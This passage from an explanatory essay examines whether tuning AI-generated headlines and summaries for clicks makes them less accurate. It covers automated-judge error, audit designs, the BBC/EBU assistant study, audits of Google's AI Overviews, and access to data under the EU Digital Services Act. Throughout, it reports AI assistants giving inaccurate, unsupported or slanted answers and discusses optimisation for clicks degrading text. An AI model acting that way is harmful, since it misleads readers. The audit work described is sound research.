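Agnoli's team compared its automated judge, a model called HallOumi, with human coders on 100 statements. The judge and the coders agreed on 81% of them. Chance would have produced about 51% agreement, so the agreement corrected for chance (κ) was 0.61.

In 16 of the 19 disagreements between HallOumi and the humans, the humans thought the cited page supported the statement and HallOumi marked it unsupported. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 100 human judgements to compare with HallOumi's 12,175, so running HallOumi on more statements would barely narrow that range.

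A judge's mistakes can also make a real difference harder to detect. Suppose it catches 80% of false headlines and wrongly flags 2% of accurate ones. It would then flag 3.6% and 4.3% of headlines when the true rates are 2% and 3%, and the company would need about 9,800 headlines per version to detect the difference. Over half of the flags on the untuned version would be mistakes. Having people recheck every flagged headline and a random sample of the others would fix much of this problem.

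The worst error a judge could make is to treat excited wording as a sign of falsehood, because it would then flag more of the tuned headlines even if both versions were equally accurate. The human-checked sample should therefore include plenty of headlines from each version, and the company should calculate the judge's error rates for each version separately.

### Checking the rejected candidates

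If the company's system generates several candidates per article, raters can also check whether the chosen ones are false more often than the rejected ones. Candidates for the same article come from the same generator, so a difference must come from the selection or from chance.

With four candidates per article and 2% of candidates false, about one article in 13 has exactly one false candidate, assuming errors are independent. If selection were unrelated to truth, the false candidate would win 25% of the time. If it were twice as likely to win as each of the others, it would win 40% of the time. About 70 such articles would be enough to distinguish these two rates, and to find them, raters would have to check every candidate for about 940 articles. The false candidate might also win less than 25% of the time, which would mean that selecting by clicks makes the feature more accurate.

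This check can't detect the effect of training the generator on clicks, since that training would change chosen and rejected candidates alike. To measure that effect, the company can vary the strength of the training and see whether the share of false outputs rises with it. It can also test the effect of selection by choosing from one, four and sixteen candidates and comparing the share of false outputs in each case with the earlier calculation.

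A steady rise in falsehood would be fairly convincing, though not conclusive. Strong optimisation for almost any score can damage text, as when Xu and Wu's headline generator produced gibberish. The company should repeat the test with a reward model trained on shuffled clicks. If falsehood rises just as steeply, the cause is the strength of the optimisation, not what readers click.

### The broadcasters' audit of AI assistants

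No company has published an audit like this for a click-tuned headline feature, but outsiders have measured AI assistants' errors on a large scale. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the biggest such studies. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and weren't chosen to provoke errors. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

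In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant the source didn't have. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
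| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

The 45% could include accurate answers with no source, so it isn't a rate of falsehood. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, but all four assistants had accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

Of these measures, added slant comes closest to measuring drama. The published counts imply that about 6% of the answers that used a broadcaster's content had a significant problem with added slant. Out-of-date information was one of the most common factual problems, and three of the assistants still named Francis as Pope after his death. That looks more like ordinary error than a tendency to sensationalize, but nobody scored the false statements for drama.

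The blind rating, shared questions and written definitions are worth copying, but the study doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. Project teams reviewed every significant problem that the journalists reported, which would remove false alarms but wouldn't find problems the journalists had missed. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

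In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell to 37%, from 51% in a smaller study it had run six months earlier. Some of that improvement may come from easier questions, because the second study was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published another round. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

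### Audits of AI summaries in 2026

The broadcasters left out Google's AI Overviews because Google often didn't show them for news questions. Xu and colleagues have since audited them by running 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, 13.7% of which returned overviews. Of the 98,020 claims in those overviews, 11.0% lacked support. That includes 4.1% that the cited pages contradicted or disagreed about and 7.0% that the researchers couldn't find in those pages. They didn't read cited social media posts or videos, so some of the 7.0% may have had support there.

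In September, Agnoli's team submitted 3,611 health questions and estimated that the cited pages failed to support about 43% of the cited statements. The health questions were longer and harder, and the two teams used different judges and divided the text differently, so the results don't show that overviews are four times worse on health. Because an error rate from one audit can't serve as the baseline for another, the tuned and untuned versions have to go through the same test.

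One measure can improve while another gets worse. According to The Decoder, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI overviews on 4,326 searches, before and after Google upgraded the model behind them. The overviews became more accurate, but the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't confirm rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

Omissions can matter as much as false statements. Agnoli's team found that 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content. They also cite *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,508 baby-care and pregnancy searches and found that most overviews lacked basic medical safeguards. Serra-Garcia's experiment suggested that writing for clicks may do more harm by omitting information than by stating falsehoods.

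### Why outsiders seldom find the cause

Outside researchers can collect a feature's text and compare it with the sources, but they can't see the click records or rejected candidates, or run an untuned version. Agnoli's team had the same problem with a simpler question. The team found no link between an overview's accuracy and whether its citations supported it, but couldn't tell why. Gemini may have relied on its training, or written the answer first and looked for citations afterwards. To find out, the team would have had to compare the overviews with Gemini's answers to the same questions without retrieved pages.

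Outsiders can randomise what users see. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment that found AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without improving reported satisfaction. But the experiment tested the effect of showing overviews, not of how Google had trained them.

Auditors could also have a publicly available model write headlines for the same articles under the same word limit. If Discover's headlines were false twice as often as that model's, the comparison wouldn't show whether the cause was Google's model, its instructions or its use of clicks. The best evidence about falsehoods in Facebook's feed came from leaked documents describing the company's own tests, and legal discovery could produce similar records about an AI feature.

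### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can make some of these records available. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. According to Search Engine Journal, the main extra duties of these companies are to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services and algorithms, undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and share data with regulators and vetted researchers.

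Systemic risks include threats to public health, elections and fundamental rights. A pattern of false summaries about vaccines or candidates could qualify, but a wrong headline about a games console almost certainly wouldn't. The yearly audit checks compliance with the Act, so an auditor could approve the company's procedures for assessing risk without having anyone rate a sample of headlines.

Google Search, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram are designated under the Act. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the Act could cover a large AI model built into a designated service. On that view, the Act covers AI Overviews, TikTok's suggested searches and Meta's questions under posts. Whether it covers Discover is less certain, because Discover is a feed, not a search engine. It probably doesn't cover Apple's notification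 summaries, because they are a function of the phone.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* says it is the first generative AI service under these rules and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The decision strengthens the case for covering AI summaries, because it treats a service that writes answers as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to stay open until the Commission starts supervising the service.

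Researchers who want click records or rejected candidates have to apply through a regulator and connect their request to a systemic risk, and the company can object that the data would reveal trade secrets. The data-access rules also don't require a company to store its rejected candidates or build an untuned version, so a researcher could get access and still be unable to run the most useful tests.

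### Disclosure elsewhere

Where no such law applies, companies would have to publish more voluntarily, or other governments would have to require it. The EBU and BBC want AI developers to publish their accuracy results regularly, by language and market. Those results would show how often a feature is wrong, but not whether clicks contribute to the errors. To show that, a company would also have to disclose whether it uses clicks to train the generator, choose among candidates or decide which version to keep, and publish the results of a comparison like the one described here.

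Better still, an AI company could release the data, as Upworthy's owner did. Its archive would also need to include the full source articles, which Upworthy's archive lacks, and the candidates that no user saw.

Google could start by adding the AI-written headlines, and the clicks on each one, to the report that it already gives publishers on Discover.
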